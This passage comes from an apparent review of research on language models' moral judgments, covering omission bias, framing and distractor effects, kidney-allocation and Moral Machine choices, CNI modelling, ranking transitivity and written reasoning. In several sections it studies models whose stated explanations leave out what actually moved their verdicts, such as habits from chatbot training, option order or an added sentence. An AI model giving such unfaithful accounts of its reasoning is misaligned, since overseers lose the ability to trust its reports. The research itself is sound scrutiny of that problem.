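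The layout of the question can matter too. Oh and Demberg (2025) found in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements* that models' moral answers were highly sensitive to changes as small as relabelling "Case 1" and "Case 2" as "(A)" and "(B)". *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) separates the effect of the verdict from the effects of the answer word and the order of the options. Across ten leading models, 20 dilemmas and 1.35 million trials, the balance of these effects differed from model to model, and the largest apparent biases came almost entirely from the form of the question.

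In their fourth experiment, Cheung and colleagues looked for the source of the two biases by comparing three versions of Llama 3.1. The version tuned as a chatbot showed both biases strongly. The base model did not, and neither did Centaur, the version trained on people's answers in psychology experiments. Since Centaur also had further training, further training alone doesn't explain the biases, and the more likely cause is something specific to making a chatbot. If that is right, when a chatbot defends inaction with a moral principle, its explanation may leave out the influence of a habit it acquired in training. But the comparison covers only one family of models, and identifying which part of the chatbot training was responsible would take experiments on the training itself.

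### Reversing what happens by default

*OMIT the Action* (Lee, Song and colleagues, 2026), the newest study of omission bias, covers far more dilemmas and presents each in two versions with opposite defaults. In one dilemma, you have hit a deer with your car and it lies badly injured. In the first version, a friend who knows how to kill it humanely will do so only if you say so, and you are asked whether you will have your friend do it. In the second, the friend will kill the deer unless you object, and you are asked whether you will stop your friend.

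A model that thinks the deer should die will answer "yes" and then "no". One that thinks it should live will answer "no" and then "yes". Lee and colleagues count "no" to both as omission bias and "yes" to both as action bias:

omission bias rate = (pairs answered "no" both times) / (all pairs with two usable answers)

The dilemmas came from the 680 ambiguous cases in MoralChoice, the collection Sauter and Schirmer also used. GPT-5 rewrote them as pairs, 657 of which were usable. GPT-4.1 mini then answered every pair five times, each time as a different kind of moral philosopher, such as a utilitarian or a Kantian. Lee and colleagues kept the 218 pairs in which at least one philosopher consistently favoured one outcome and another consistently favoured the opposite. The tested models were not asked to play a role and had to answer "yes" or "no" without reasons.

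Eight models answered "no" to both versions in 30% of pairs on average. The rate ranged from 55% for Gemma 3 12B, a small open model from Google, to 6% for Gemini 2.0 Flash. Larger models did better than smaller ones of the same family. The difference was greatest for Llama 3.1, where the rate fell from 49% with 8 billion parameters to 11% with 70 billion. These figures are high partly because of how Lee and colleagues chose the pairs. On the 439 pairs they set aside, the average was about 12%.

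Lee and colleagues call omission bias pervasive. Every model answered "no" to both versions of some dilemmas, but a model answering at random would do so a quarter of the time, and would answer "yes" to both just as often. The difference between the two rates is better evidence. Gemma 3 12B answered "yes" to both in only 1% of pairs, far less often than it answered "no" to both. Gemini 2.0 Flash leaned the other way, answering "yes" to both in 23%. Two of the five models in a supplementary test also leaned slightly towards "yes": GPT-4o (6% "no", 9% "yes") and Grok 4.3 (12% and 15%). Yet Cheung and colleagues found a strong preference for inaction in four models, including GPT-4o. Their dilemmas and prompts were different, so the results don't strictly conflict, but together they make it hard to treat the preference as a fixed trait of the model.

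A more basic problem with the design is that "no" means inaction in both versions, so OMIT includes only the equivalents of the first and third questions from the email example. Its omission bias rate may therefore include a preference for the word "no". Lee and colleagues suggest that the bias isn't just an effect of the prompt's wording, but their two questions can't establish this. Adding "Will you leave the deer alone?" and "Will you let your friend go ahead?" would settle it.

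They also tested whether different instructions would make the eight models more consistent. The table shows the averages.

| Instruction | "No" to both | "Yes" to both | Same outcome both times |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Answer directly | 30.0% | 6.2% | 63.7% |
| Reason step by step, then answer | 14.0% | 14.3% | 71.7% |
| State a moral principle, then apply it | 20.7% | 11.1% | 68.2% |
| Answer, argue the opposite, answer again | 40.4% | 5.3% | 54.3% |
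| Answer, imagine the default reversed, answer again | 56.7% | 1.3% | 42.0% |

Reasoning helped when it came before any answer but hurt when it followed a tentative one. Lee and colleagues suspect that a hasty "no" leads the model to rationalise inaction. The results fit this explanation, but the instructions also differed in other ways. Llama 3.1 8B was an exception to the average pattern. When told to state a principle first, it answered "no" to both versions 90% of the time, up from 49%.

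Lee and colleagues then read the step-by-step reasoning for 517 cases in which a model had originally said "no" twice, looking for named theories or principles such as utilitarianism or autonomy. These appeared in 38% of the cases where the model now favoured the same outcome both times, 30% of those where it still said "no" twice, and 44% of those where it had switched to "yes" twice. So citing a principle was a poor sign that the model was applying one consistently.

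### Irrelevant events and stated feelings

Some details have nothing to do with the question or the choice. In *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?*, Shaw, Hahn and colleagues (2026) collected 30 short texts and 30 images that were pleasant, neutral or unpleasant. One text might describe a picnic, another getting ready for work and another a foul smell. For the MoralChoice dilemmas, they put a text before each one and joined the two with the word "Later". They tested the texts on GPT-4.1 and three small open models.

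In ambiguous dilemmas, adding a distracting text changed the probability of choosing a given option by 10 to 21 percentage points on average. Distracting texts also changed answers in some clear cases. Unpleasant texts made Llama 3.2 3B about 30 points less likely to choose the plainly moral option, such as helping the victim of a hit-and-run. However, in every model, unpleasant texts lowered that probability by at most 9 points more than neutral texts did, so most of Llama's drop came from adding a text, whether or not it was unpleasant.

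The unpleasantness of a text mattered more when models judged other people's everyday behaviour. Gemma 3 4B became 48 percentage points more likely to call an act wrong after an unpleasant text than after no text, and 53 points more likely than after a neutral one. The effects were consistently smaller in GPT-4.1, so the largest figures are probably weak evidence about today's leading models. Telling models to ignore irrelevant context did not reliably help, and it made two of the small models worse.

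Shaw and colleagues also asked the models for reasons in 250 conflicts from the Reddit forum. The distractors moved the probabilities of some verdicts by as much as 28 points on average, but the moral foundations that the models invoked did not vary significantly. The kind of reason the models gave therefore showed little sign of what had caused the shift. This result does not establish whether a model would report the influence if asked directly.

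In *Do Emotions Influence Moral Judgment in Large Language Models?*, Saim and Jiang (2026) changed the narrator's feelings instead. GPT-5.1 wrote two versions of each of 4,678 contested situations from the same forum, one with an added positive emotion and one with an added negative emotion. When the narrator was buying a pedigree puppy rather than adopting a shelter dog, the positive version began with "Feeling joy" and the negative one with "Feeling remorse". Seven models rated how acceptable each version was on a scale from 1 to 7.

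Positive emotions generally raised the ratings and negative ones lowered them. Smaller models' ratings tended to change more. Qwen3 8B's rose by 1.21 points with positive emotions and fell by 1.15 with negative ones, while GPT-5.1's rose by 0.12 and fell by 0.24. But remorse led the models to rate acts as more acceptable, and relief tended to lower their ratings, perhaps because people feel relieved when they have got away with something.

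Saim and Jiang report that emotion reversed up to 20% of binary moral judgments, but the models in this test rated claims rather than giving binary judgments. Each group had four similar claims, two reasonable and two not, such as expecting a boyfriend to pay for dinner because it is your birthday or because you cheated on him. A reversal meant that the unreasonable pair received the higher average rating once the emotion was added. The rate was 20% for Llama 3.1 8B with negative emotions and 3% or 4% for GPT-5.1, depending on the emotion.

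Four people rated 100 of the forum situations. On average, both kinds of emotion slightly raised their ratings, and only one person showed the models' usual pattern. Saim and Jiang conclude that people don't share the models' shifts, but four people are too few to show that. Each person also rated all three versions of every situation, so they could have noticed what was changing and tried to be consistent, whereas the models rated each version separately.

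### Retelling everyday conflicts

*The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (van Nuenen and Sachdeva, 2026) makes the most careful comparison with background variation. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva had Gemini 2.5 Flash rewrite 2,939 posts from the Reddit forum in 11 ways. Four other models then assigned one of five verdicts: narrator at fault, other party at fault, both at fault, neither at fault, or not enough information. They also ran the original posts three times to measure how often each model's verdict changed when the post stayed the same.

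Trivial edits, such as changing the weather, altered 7.5% of verdicts. The models disagreed with themselves 8.3% of the time on average, so in general the edits had no detectable effect. GPT-4.1 may be an exception, since trivial edits changed 7.3% of its verdicts and it disagreed with itself only 3.9% of the time.

Changing how the story was told altered 24.3% of verdicts. Third-person retellings had a larger effect than first-person ones. Point of view may not explain all of this, because the retellings also dropped the forum's slang and the models received instructions fitted to each format. Changing the instructions alone had similar-sized effects. Asking for the explanation before the verdict changed 22.8% of verdicts on the original posts, and moving the same instructions to a different part of the prompt changed 22.5%.

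Van Nuenen and Sachdeva also added single sentences designed to sway the verdict. In one post, a man describes questioning his girlfriend's decision to drink caffeinated tea, which often gives her severe anxiety. Three of the four models said that nobody was at fault. When the researchers replaced his closing question about whether he was in the wrong with "I don't think I did anything wrong here," all three switched to blaming him.

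Claude 3.7 Sonnet now wrote that he was "overstepping boundaries", and Qwen2.5 called him "judgmental and unsupportive". These criticisms are plausible, but they apply just as well to the original post, where he behaved in exactly the same way, so they can't explain why the verdict changed.

### When a shift is a mistake

Such a shift is not necessarily an error. *LLMs displaying less cognitive bias are not necessarily better decision makers* points out that mental shortcuts often serve people well, and considers judging a bias by how well it performs. This standard is sensible for medical diagnoses, which later events can confirm or refute, but less useful for moral judgments, because people disagree about what counts as performing well.

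The clearest errors are pairs of answers that contradict each other, such as those implying that someone should both leave the call and stay on it. Saying "no" to both versions of the deer case is less clearly a mistake, since someone could be unwilling to order the killing and also think it wrong to stop a friend who has decided to do it. The foul smell is hard to defend as a moral consideration, but a model influenced by it might be answering a different question. Shaw and colleagues found Qwen3 4B's reasoning discussing how an earlier bad experience with a roommate "might influence their decision". The model seems to have been predicting what the person would do, which is a reasonable use of the information if the question asks for that.

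The emotions in Saim and Jiang's templates are less clearly irrelevant. One template begins "Out of [emotion]", which gives the motive for the act, and in many moral theories it matters whether someone acted out of compassion or anger. Remorse suggests that the person recognises a wrong and may not repeat it. That is arguably a reason to think better of the person, though not obviously of the act, which the models were rating.

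A narrator's self-criticism is the hardest case. Adding "I feel like I messed up here" changes nothing that happened in the story. But the narrator, unlike the model, was there, so the remark is some evidence that the account leaves out something discreditable. "This isn't the first time I've reacted this way" also adds a new fact. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva acknowledge that their sentences mix evidence with rhetoric. The sentence that moved verdicts furthest towards blaming the narrator, by 4.3 points, reported that other people blamed the narrator. That is also evidence, although those people may have heard only the narrator's side.

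A further experiment could help to separate the two by varying how much the self-criticism reveals about the incident. The story might mention that the narrator apologises constantly, even for things nobody minds. The narrator's guilt would then be weaker evidence about this incident, so the remark should shift a model's judgment less than before if the model treats it as evidence, and about as much if the model simply reacts to guilty-sounding words. In both cases the remark would be part of the cause of the judgment, and a faithful explanation would have to include it.

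## Estimating how much weight each consideration carries

Changing one fact in a story shows whether that fact affects a verdict. But most moral choices involve several considerations. A model may favour both saving more people and saving the young, for example. To find out how many lives it would give up to save the young, a researcher needs many cases in which the two considerations conflict to different degrees. The resulting estimates are the model's revealed weights, which researchers can compare with the model's own account of what it weighed.

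### From choices to weights

Suppose a runaway vehicle will hit one of two groups, and a model must choose which group to save. The researcher writes several thousand versions of this scenario, randomly setting the size of each group and whether its members are all young or all elderly. If the young groups were always larger, it would be impossible to tell whether the model was responding to size or age.

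The usual method of analysis is logistic regression. It multiplies each difference between the two groups by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total, *d*, into a probability:

P(save group A) = 1 / (1 + e^(−d))

d = w_lives × (lives in A − lives in B) + w_young × (young in A − young in B)

Here "young" is 1 for a young group and 0 for an elderly one. A computer searches for the weights that make the model's actual choices most probable.

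Suppose the estimated weights are 0.4 per life and 0.8 for youth. When the groups are the same size and only group A is young, *d* is 0.8 and the model saves group A about 69% of the time. This falls to 60% if the elderly group has one more member and 50% if it has two more, so youth carries as much weight as two extra lives. If the model's explanation was that it had considered only the number of lives, that explanation would be false, because it would then have saved each group half the time when they were the same size.

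The ratio between the weights is often more informative than their size. A second model with weights of 4 for each life and 8 for youth would also treat youth as worth two lives, but it would save the young group more than 99.9% of the time when the numbers were equal. The larger weights make its choices more consistent without changing how much it values youth relative to lives.

The formula can include other terms, such as one for whichever group the question mentions first, so that any effect of order gets its own weight. Researchers can use a different formula if the answers are on a scale. *The Moral Mind(s) of Large Language Models* (2024), for instance, estimated each model's ideal answer to each of five moral questions and the importance of each question to that model.

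### The Moral Machine

The largest study of this kind on people is the Moral Machine, which Edmond Awad and colleagues published in 2018. According to *Auditing LLM-Governed Social Robots with Culture-Specific Moral Gradients* (2026), 2.3 million participants in 233 countries made 39.61 million choices about whom a self-driving car should spare. *Exploring Persona-dependent LLM Alignment for the Moral Machine Experiment* (2025) lists the nine factors: the characters' age, number, gender, fitness, social status and species (humans or pets), whether they were obeying the law, whether they were passengers or pedestrians, and whether the car had to change course.

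Awad and colleagues reported an "average marginal component effect" for each factor. This is the change in the probability of sparing a character when that factor changes, averaged over the other factors. The effect for youth was 0.49, meaning that people were 49 percentage points more likely to spare the young than the elderly.

An effect in percentage points is easier to understand than a regression weight, but it depends more on which cases the researcher includes. In the invented example, the effect of youth is 38 points when the groups are the same size (69% minus 31%). If one group instead always has four more members than the other, and the larger group is young half the time, the effect falls to 23 points. The weight of youth is still 0.8, but the difference in numbers now decides more of the choices. A fair comparison between models and people therefore needs a similar mix of cases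 for both. *ConjointNet* (2025) notes that the Moral Machine did not fully randomise its scenarios, although this type of analysis requires it.

Researchers have since given language models the same kinds of dilemmas, sometimes to test the models' explanations of their choices. *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models* (2026) generated 10,000 scenarios and estimated all nine effects for each model. It then combined each model's differences from the human effects into a single distance, which is convenient for ranking models but less useful for explaining their verdicts. Two models could be equally far from people, one because it ignores age and the other because it ignores whether pedestrians are crossing legally.

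### Who gets the kidney

Two models can agree on each attribute separately and still make different choices when the attributes conflict. Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2025) found this in *Who Gets the Kidney?*, when they asked nine models which of two patients should receive the only available kidney. They compared the models' answers with those of participants in earlier studies.

The patients in the first experiment differed in age, drinking habits and number of dependents. In nine of the 14 questions, they differed in only one attribute. The models mostly agreed with the majority of people in favouring younger patients and lighter drinkers, but they disagreed about dependents. Claude 3.5 Haiku preferred the patient with fewer. GPT-4o and two DeepSeek models preferred the patient with more, as people did, but only when everything else was equal.

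The second experiment tested priorities more directly. Each patient was 30 or 70 years old, had one drink a month or five a day, and either was otherwise healthy or had skin cancer in remission. That makes eight possible patients and 28 pairs. Dickerson and colleagues compared how often the models chose each patient with how often 289 people did.

When choosing which patient should get a kidney, people generally put age first, but many models put drinking first. Several models based every choice on one attribute. The DeepSeek models always chose the younger patient, while Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B always chose the lighter drinker. People were more flexible, and could prefer a 70-year-old to a 30-year-old who drank heavily and had had cancer. Hadi Hosseini, who led the study, told Penn State's news service that models "fixate on a single factor, like drinking habits" (Fetzer, 2026,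 *Who gets the kidney?*).

"Fixate" may be too strong a word for what this experiment shows. Suppose a model gives youth a weight of 5, light drinking 2 and good health 1, and always chooses the patient with the higher total. It will always choose the younger patient, because 5 is more than 2 and 1 together. A model that looks at age first and uses the other attributes only to break ties would make the same 28 choices. Telling the two models apart would require smaller age differences, such as a choice between a 40-year-old heavy drinker and a 42-year-old who hardly drinks.

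A further set of questions used trade-offs that had divided people in earlier research. The models gave relatively more weight than people did to the years of life a transplant would add and to how much the patient would work afterwards, and relatively less to time on the waiting list and to obesity.

The models also showed little indecision. When Dickerson and colleagues added the option of flipping a coin, people used it across most of the questions, but the models rarely did. Of the models, Claude 3.5 Haiku used it most, though still much less than people. Replacing the coin flip with "Both patients are too similar" or "I need more information" made little difference overall.

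Training on people's decisions only partly fixed this. Dickerson and colleagues trained four open models on 30 choices from each of 132 people, then tested them on ten more from each person. When there was no option to flip a coin, training raised the best model's accuracy from 58% to 77%. When there was, the models learned to use it, but more than 60% of their coin flips were in cases where the person had made a choice.

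A follow-up by Hosseini, Khanna and Pierce (2026), *The Judgment-Consequence Gap*, complicates the finding about indecision. They tested 12 newer models, seven of them both with and without a reasoning mode. When only one of the two patients had a history of heavy drinking, drug use or smoking, 67.6% of people gave the kidney to the other patient. Models did so only 9.4% of the time with reasoning switched on and 24.7% of the time without it. Most models nearly always chose to decide at random, even when the researchers reworded that option.

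The models seem to have chosen a lottery because they judged it the right answer, and probably not out of indecision. They rated choosing on the basis of past behaviour as unfair, at 5.6 on a seven-point scale, compared with 3.9 for people. But they rated the patient about as responsible for that behaviour as people did (4.43 and 4.42 out of 5).

Drinking carried much more weight in the earlier study than in this one. Hosseini and colleagues point out that their new scenario made the medical effects of the behaviour equal, so drinking no longer suggested that a transplant would be less likely to succeed. The older models' judgments may therefore have depended on prognosis rather than blame. But the two studies tested different models, and the newer ones may weigh the considerations differently. Running the older models on the new scenario would help to distinguish these explanations. In either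 case, a large weight on drinking doesn't show why drinking affects a model's judgments, so it can't by itself confirm an explanation based on blame or prognosis.

### One utilitarian score, several causes

The same problem arises with the word "utilitarian". *Beyond Trolleyology* (Gawronski and Ng, 2024) describes two flaws in standard trolley dilemmas. First, choosing the utilitarian option always means rejecting the deontological one. People with many psychopathic traits tend to make more utilitarian choices, probably because they care less about doing harm rather than because they care more about other people's welfare. Second, the utilitarian option usually requires action, so someone who prefers to do nothing will look like a deontologist.

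The CNI model, a statistical model from psychology, is meant to separate these influences. Its three parameters measure sensitivity to consequences (C), sensitivity to moral norms (N) and a general preference for inaction (I). Estimating them requires four versions of each dilemma.

In one example, you direct a hospital where a foreign student has caught a contagious virus. A medication would stop the virus from spreading, but its side effects would kill the student, so a moral norm forbids giving it to her. In one version, the virus is deadly to children and the elderly, so giving the medication would do more good than harm. In another, it causes only stomach cramps, so the medication would do more harm than good. In the other two versions, you decide whether to take the student out of quarantine and send her home for treatment that would save her life. Here the norm calls for action, and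 the virus again either could kill others or would only give them stomach cramps.

The CNI model assumes that a person follows the consequences with probability C. If they don't, they follow the norm with probability N. If neither decides the matter, they do nothing with probability I and act with probability 1 − I. When the norm forbids an act that would do more good than harm, there are therefore two ways to end up acting. The consequences can decide, or neither consideration does and the person acts by default:

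P(act) = C + (1 − C)(1 − N)(1 − I)

The table shows the same reasoning applied to all four versions for three invented language models. The last four columns show how often each model acts in each version.

| | C | N | I | Forbidden, more good than harm | Forbidden, more harm than good | Required, more good than harm | Required, more harm than good |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Model X | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 60% | 10% | 90% | 40% |
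| Model Y | 0.2 | 0 | 0.5 | 60% | 40% | 60% | 40% |
| Model Z | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0 | 60% | 40% | 100% | 80% |

A trolley problem tests only the first of these four situations, where all three models give the utilitarian answer 60% of the time. Model X does so mainly because it is sensitive to consequences, even though it is also the most sensitive to norms. Model Y is insensitive to norms, and Model Z acts whenever nothing else determines its answer. If all three generated the explanation that they had acted for the greater good, it would fit Model X much better than the other two.

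Real groups of people differ in this way too. *More utilitarian judgment in Internet addiction?* reports an N of 0.197 for people with internet addiction and 0.364 for a control group, with no significant difference in C or I. I is a less reliable measure than C or N. Gawronski and Ng report that when people retook the test a month later, their two sets of scores correlated at 0.81 for C and 0.84 for N, but only 0.41 for I.

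Asking for an explanation may change these numbers. *Thinking About Reasons for One’s Choices Increases Sensitivity to Moral Norms* found that people had a higher N after thinking about their reasons. Something similar might happen in models, because Samway and colleagues found more deontological considerations in reasoning written before a decision than in explanations written afterwards. Researchers who estimate weights from quick answers should therefore be careful about comparing those weights with reasons from a conversation in which the model thought first.

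### Models that deliberate in groups

In *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One*, Keshmirian, Baltaji and colleagues (2025) used the four types of CNI dilemma to study what happens when models discuss a case. They tested six models alone and in groups of two or three copies of the same model. The groups talked for six rounds and tried to agree on how acceptable an act was, on a scale from 1 to 7.

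When the models answered alone, QwQ gave the most utilitarian ratings in dilemmas about directly harming someone (3.56 on average) and GPT-4.1 gave the least utilitarian (2.66). Discussion made all six models more accepting of such harm, though for GPT-4.1 the effect was significant only in groups of three. Overall, discussion raised the odds of a higher rating by about 80%. It did not significantly change ratings when the harm was indirect, such as harm caused by flipping a switch.

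Groups of people also become more utilitarian, and a previous study with the CNI model attributed this entirely to greater sensitivity to consequences (C). Keshmirian and colleagues saw the same pattern when they combined the results from all the language models. Ratings rose significantly only for acts that both did more good than harm and followed the norm, which they took as a sign of a higher C.

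That doesn't follow from the CNI model. When an act is both required and beneficial, a higher C makes it more likely, but so does a higher N or a weaker preference for inaction. A higher C should also have made the groups less willing to act when acting would do more harm than good, but Keshmirian and colleagues found no significant change in those cases. They compared average ratings and did not report estimates of C, N and I, which would have addressed the question more directly.

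Individual models seemed to change in different ways. GPT-4.1's groups became more accepting only of beneficial acts that broke a norm, which suggests they were more willing to make exceptions. That result was only just significant (p = 0.049), so it needs repeating. The account of Llama 3.3 is hard to interpret because Keshmirian and colleagues define one type of dilemma as having the best outcome but describe it in their results as having the worst.

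### Do models have stable weights?

If a model's ratings depend on whether it has just talked to a copy of itself, a weight estimated in one setting may not apply in another. Sauter and Schirmer also found large shifts in a dilemma about banning a controversial user from a social media platform. Spelling out the harm the user might cause shifted people's preferences moderately but completely reversed those of some models. Several GPT-4 and Claude models also reversed their preferences when the added text mentioned "sleepless nights and anxiety".

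Such reversals don't rule out stable weights, since a model might always give great weight to suffering once someone mentions it. A more direct test is whether a model's choices are transitive. If a model judges disloyalty worse than unfairness, and unfairness worse than disrespect, it should judge disloyalty worse than disrespect. If it instead judges disrespect worse than disloyalty, its choices are circular, and no fixed set of weights for the three wrongs can explain them.

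In *Do large language models rank moral values?*, Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026) ran this test on five models between January and April 2026. The models had to choose the worse of two briefly described acts, each of which violated one of seven moral principles (physical care, emotional care, fairness, liberty, authority, loyalty and sanctity). They did this for all 21 pairs of principles. The researchers repeated the test with six sets of acts, from the most to the least severe, and presented each pair in both orders, which gave 12 sets of choices per model and 60 in total. They read each model's probabilities for its first word directly, so chance variation between runs could not explain any inconsistency.

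In 36 of the 60 sets (60%), the model's more probable answers fitted a single ranking of the seven principles. If a coin toss decided each of the 21 pairs, the answers would fit a single ranking only about once in 400 attempts. But the preferences were often weak. Only eight sets (13%) fitted a single ranking with a probability of at least 90% for every answer, and six of those came from GPT-5.2.

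A model might instead switch between several rankings, each internally consistent. If it does, and it always judges physical harm worse than unfairness and unfairness worse than disloyalty, then every ranking it uses must put physical harm above disloyalty, so its judgments between those two should never vary. Only 13 of the 60 sets (22%) fitted a mixture of this kind.

The order of the acts caused much of the instability. In 26 of 30 comparisons, swapping which act came first changed the ranking or the places where it broke down. Even two neighbouring principles trading places would count as a change, but some changes were large. In one of Grok's sets, physical harm fell from the worst violation to the second least bad.

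When Wasson and colleagues averaged each model's 12 sets, most of this disorder disappeared. Four of the five models had a consistent ranking, which placed physical harm as the worst and disloyalty as the least bad. For GPT-5.2, DeepSeek and Grok, the averaged ranking matched none of the individual sets. A logistic regression that pools thousands of choices could create the same impression of order.

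Presenting each pair in both orders and averaging the results is a sensible way to cancel out a preference for whichever act comes first, and the average may be a reasonable estimate of how much the content matters. But the order still influenced each individual answer, so a model's explanation of one of those answers would leave out part of the cause if it cited the averaged ranking.

The rankings are also limited as evidence about moral principles. People had rated the physical harms as more severe than the acts of disloyalty in every set, so the models may have been responding to severity. Wasson and colleagues had to switch reasoning off to read the probabilities, and reasoning might make the choices more consistent. Passing the test also doesn't show that a model weighs moral values, because a program that always chose the longer description would be perfectly transitive.

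### Adding up a person's acts

Regression weights also rest on the assumption that the effects of different considerations add together. Zhang, Chen and colleagues tested this in *Is LLM's Moral Decision Compositional?* (June 2026) by checking whether ten models' judgments of single acts predicted their judgments of people who had done two things. They collected 29,134 choices about which of two people was morally better. Some choices compared people described by one of 229 acts, and others compared people described by one of 160 pairs of acts.

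Zhang and colleagues turned the choices into Elo ratings, which are used to rank chess players. Much as in logistic regression, the difference between two ratings determines the probability that one person beats the other. The sum of the two acts' ratings explained 73% of the variation in the profiles' ratings, which looks like good evidence for addition.

This evidence is weaker than it looks, because almost any rule that counts both acts would predict the profiles fairly well. Zhang and colleagues therefore compared two kinds of profile whose acts had nearly the same average total. One combined an extreme virtue with a minor wrong, and the other combined two minor virtues. On their scale, running into a burning building to save a stranger is an extreme virtue, punching a friend during an argument is a minor wrong, and returning a lost wallet is a minor virtue.

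If the models simply added up the considerations, the two kinds of profile should have had about the same rating. Instead, all ten models favoured the one with the extreme virtue, by 35 points on average. This advantage is small, equivalent to winning about 55% of the time, but it remained when Zhang and colleagues replaced the straight-line relationship with a curve, and when they used people's judgments of how extreme the acts were.

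The 25 people who judged five of these comparisons were more divided. They agreed with the models in 62% of their choices and with each other about half the time. The models may therefore share a way of combining acts that people follow less consistently, although five comparisons are not many. Profiles of two acts can't show whether models are closer to adding or averaging, because the average of two ratings is half their sum. Profiles with different numbers of acts could, because including a minor virtue alongside an extreme one should raise the total but lower the average.

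### What a good fit leaves unknown

Even a formula that predicts every choice correctly may describe the wrong process. In the CNI model, the norm matters only when the consequences haven't already decided the answer. *CAN Algorithm* proposes an alternative in which norms and consequences compete at the same time. With probability D, the stronger of the two decides the answer. Otherwise, the person falls back on a general preference for acting or not acting.

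Model X in the table has a C of 0.5 and an N of 0.6. Consequences determine 50% of its answers, norms determine 30%, and the remaining 20% depend on its default. In the alternative description, moral considerations determine 80% of the answers, and norms determine 37.5% of those. Both descriptions predict that Model X will act 60%, 10%, 90% and 40% of the time in the four situations.

Any values of C and N convert into the alternative in the same way, so the two accounts will always fit equally well, however many answers the researcher collects to these four types of dilemma. The figure for sensitivity to norms is 0.6 in one account and 0.375 in the other, so it depends on which account the researcher chose. If Model X generated an explanation that it considers the consequences first and turns to moral rules only when the consequences don't settle the answer, the researcher could not tell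 from its choices whether that was true.

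## Reading and editing the model's written reasoning

When two accounts of a model's reasoning predict the same choices, an obvious next step is to read the reasoning the model writes before it answers. Psychologists have a similar method, the think-aloud protocol. They ask someone to say whatever comes to mind while solving a problem, then transcribe the speech and sort the statements into categories. Ericsson and Simon defended reports of this kind.

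A model's written reasoning, also called chain of thought, comes before the answer, as speech does when a person thinks aloud. Psychologists hope that talking won't change how the person solves the problem, and most people could solve it in silence. But a model computes its verdict partly from the text it has already written, so the reasoning can help cause the verdict even if it is a poor record of what went on inside the network. It can also have no effect on the verdict.

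Researchers can classify the reasons in a model's written reasoning by reading it carefully or having another model read it. Testing whether the reasoning affects the verdict is a separate task, which usually requires changing the text.

### Reasons before and after the decision

Samway and colleagues first read about 100 responses from various models to trolley-style choices and found 16 kinds of reason. They classed eight as consequentialist, including saving the most lives, saving whoever has the longest to live and saving whoever will contribute most to society. The other eight are deontological and include treating everyone as equals, protecting the vulnerable, following the law and choosing at random. Gemini 2.5 Flash then labelled the reasons in all the responses. On a sample, its labels agreed well with the researchers' own (an F1 score of 0.82, where 1 would mean no missed or wrong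 labels).

The main measure is a simple subtraction:

gap = share of reasons that are consequentialist − share that are deontological

The table shows the average gap across all the models, depending on whether they reasoned or decided first.

| Groups differ in | Reasons first | Decision first |
|---|---:|---:|
| Age | 0.36 | 0.58 |
| Gender | −0.14 | 0.00 |
| Social status | −0.04 | 0.10 |
| Fitness | 0.03 | 0.24 |
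| All choices | 0.05 | 0.23 |

A gap of 0.05 means that about 53% of the reasons were consequentialist, and a gap of 0.23 means about 62%. So the reasoning before the decision was close to balanced overall, and deontological mainly compared with the explanations afterwards.

Samway and colleagues suggest that a model forced to answer at once relies on associations it learned in training, such as those between kinds of people, and then finds good consequences to justify its choice, much as people give after-the-fact reasons in Haidt's account. This explanation may be right, but the models also made different choices depending on whether they reasoned or decided first. On a scale from 0 (always saving the smaller group) to 1 (always saving the larger), they scored 0.79 when they reasoned first and 0.64 when they decided first, so the two sets of reasons are partly for different decisions. A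 model that saves one doctor instead of five criminals can't cite the number of people in the car's path, but it can cite the doctor's future patients, which also counts as a consequentialist reason. Comparing only the cases where both orders led to the same choice would remove this problem.

The prompts also differed in wording. When Samway and colleagues asked for a decision followed by a "scratchpad", the models usually wrote the scratchpad first anyway, so the researchers renamed it "reasoning" in that condition. The change of name could account for some of the shift.

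Oddly, the models gave more deontological reasons in the condition where they saved more lives. This may be partly because of how the reasons were classified. Samway and colleagues count appeals to the equal worth of everyone as deontological, but utilitarians also count every life equally, so such an appeal could fit either theory. Models that made this appeal more often also tended to save the larger group more often.

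The shift alone can't show which set of reasons is faithful, but Samway and colleagues also found that, across models, the reasons written before a decision were more strongly correlated with how often the model saved the larger group than the reasons written afterwards. They take this as a sign that the earlier reasoning is more faithful, but concede that they can't establish causality. A strong inclination to save more people could make a model both write about numbers and choose the larger group, even if the choice didn't depend on the writing.

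Reasoning before an answer does not always lean towards deontology either. Samway and colleagues compared six models trained to reason before answering with similar models prompted to think step by step. In five of the six pairs, the model trained to reason gave more consequentialist reasons. For example, the gap was 0.18 for QwQ 32B and −0.09 for Qwen 2.5 32B.

The moral reasoning in a response does not always support the verdict. In one response, a model choosing between five men and five homeless people wrote that it might be slightly better to save the group with the higher social standing, and then saved the homeless people. One of the labels Gemini gave this reasoning was "save the underprivileged", which is nearly the opposite of the stated argument. In another response, a model choosing between two criminals and two women found no moral reason to prefer either pair and wrote that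 it would take "the first group as presented". This response gave position as a reason, which Nisbett and Wilson's shoppers never did, but only swapping the two groups would show whether position determined the choice.

### Kohlberg's stages

The psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg classified moral reasoning by how people argued, whichever option they chose. In his best-known dilemma, a man, Heinz, can't afford the only drug that might save his dying wife and has to decide whether to steal it. Someone at stage 1 might say that Heinz shouldn't steal because he would go to prison. Someone at stage 4 might say that society depends on people obeying the law. Someone at stage 6 might say that a life matters more than property.

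Kasat, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning or Rhetoric?*, applied these stages to 13 language models. They gave each model six classic dilemmas, including Heinz's, the trolley problem and a doctor deciding whether to tell a patient the truth. They used three kinds of prompt: a direct question, an instruction to reason step by step, and an instruction to answer as a moral philosopher. Another language model then assigned each response to a stage. The table compares the results with the paper's rough percentages for people.

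| Stage | What the reasons appeal to | People | Models |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| 1 | Avoiding punishment | 5% | 0% |
| 2 | Self-interest | 10% | 1% |
| 3 | Other people's expectations | 15% | 3% |
| 4 | Law and social order | 50% | 10% |
| 5 | Rights and the social contract | 15% | 55% |
| 6 | Universal ethical principles | 5% | 31% |

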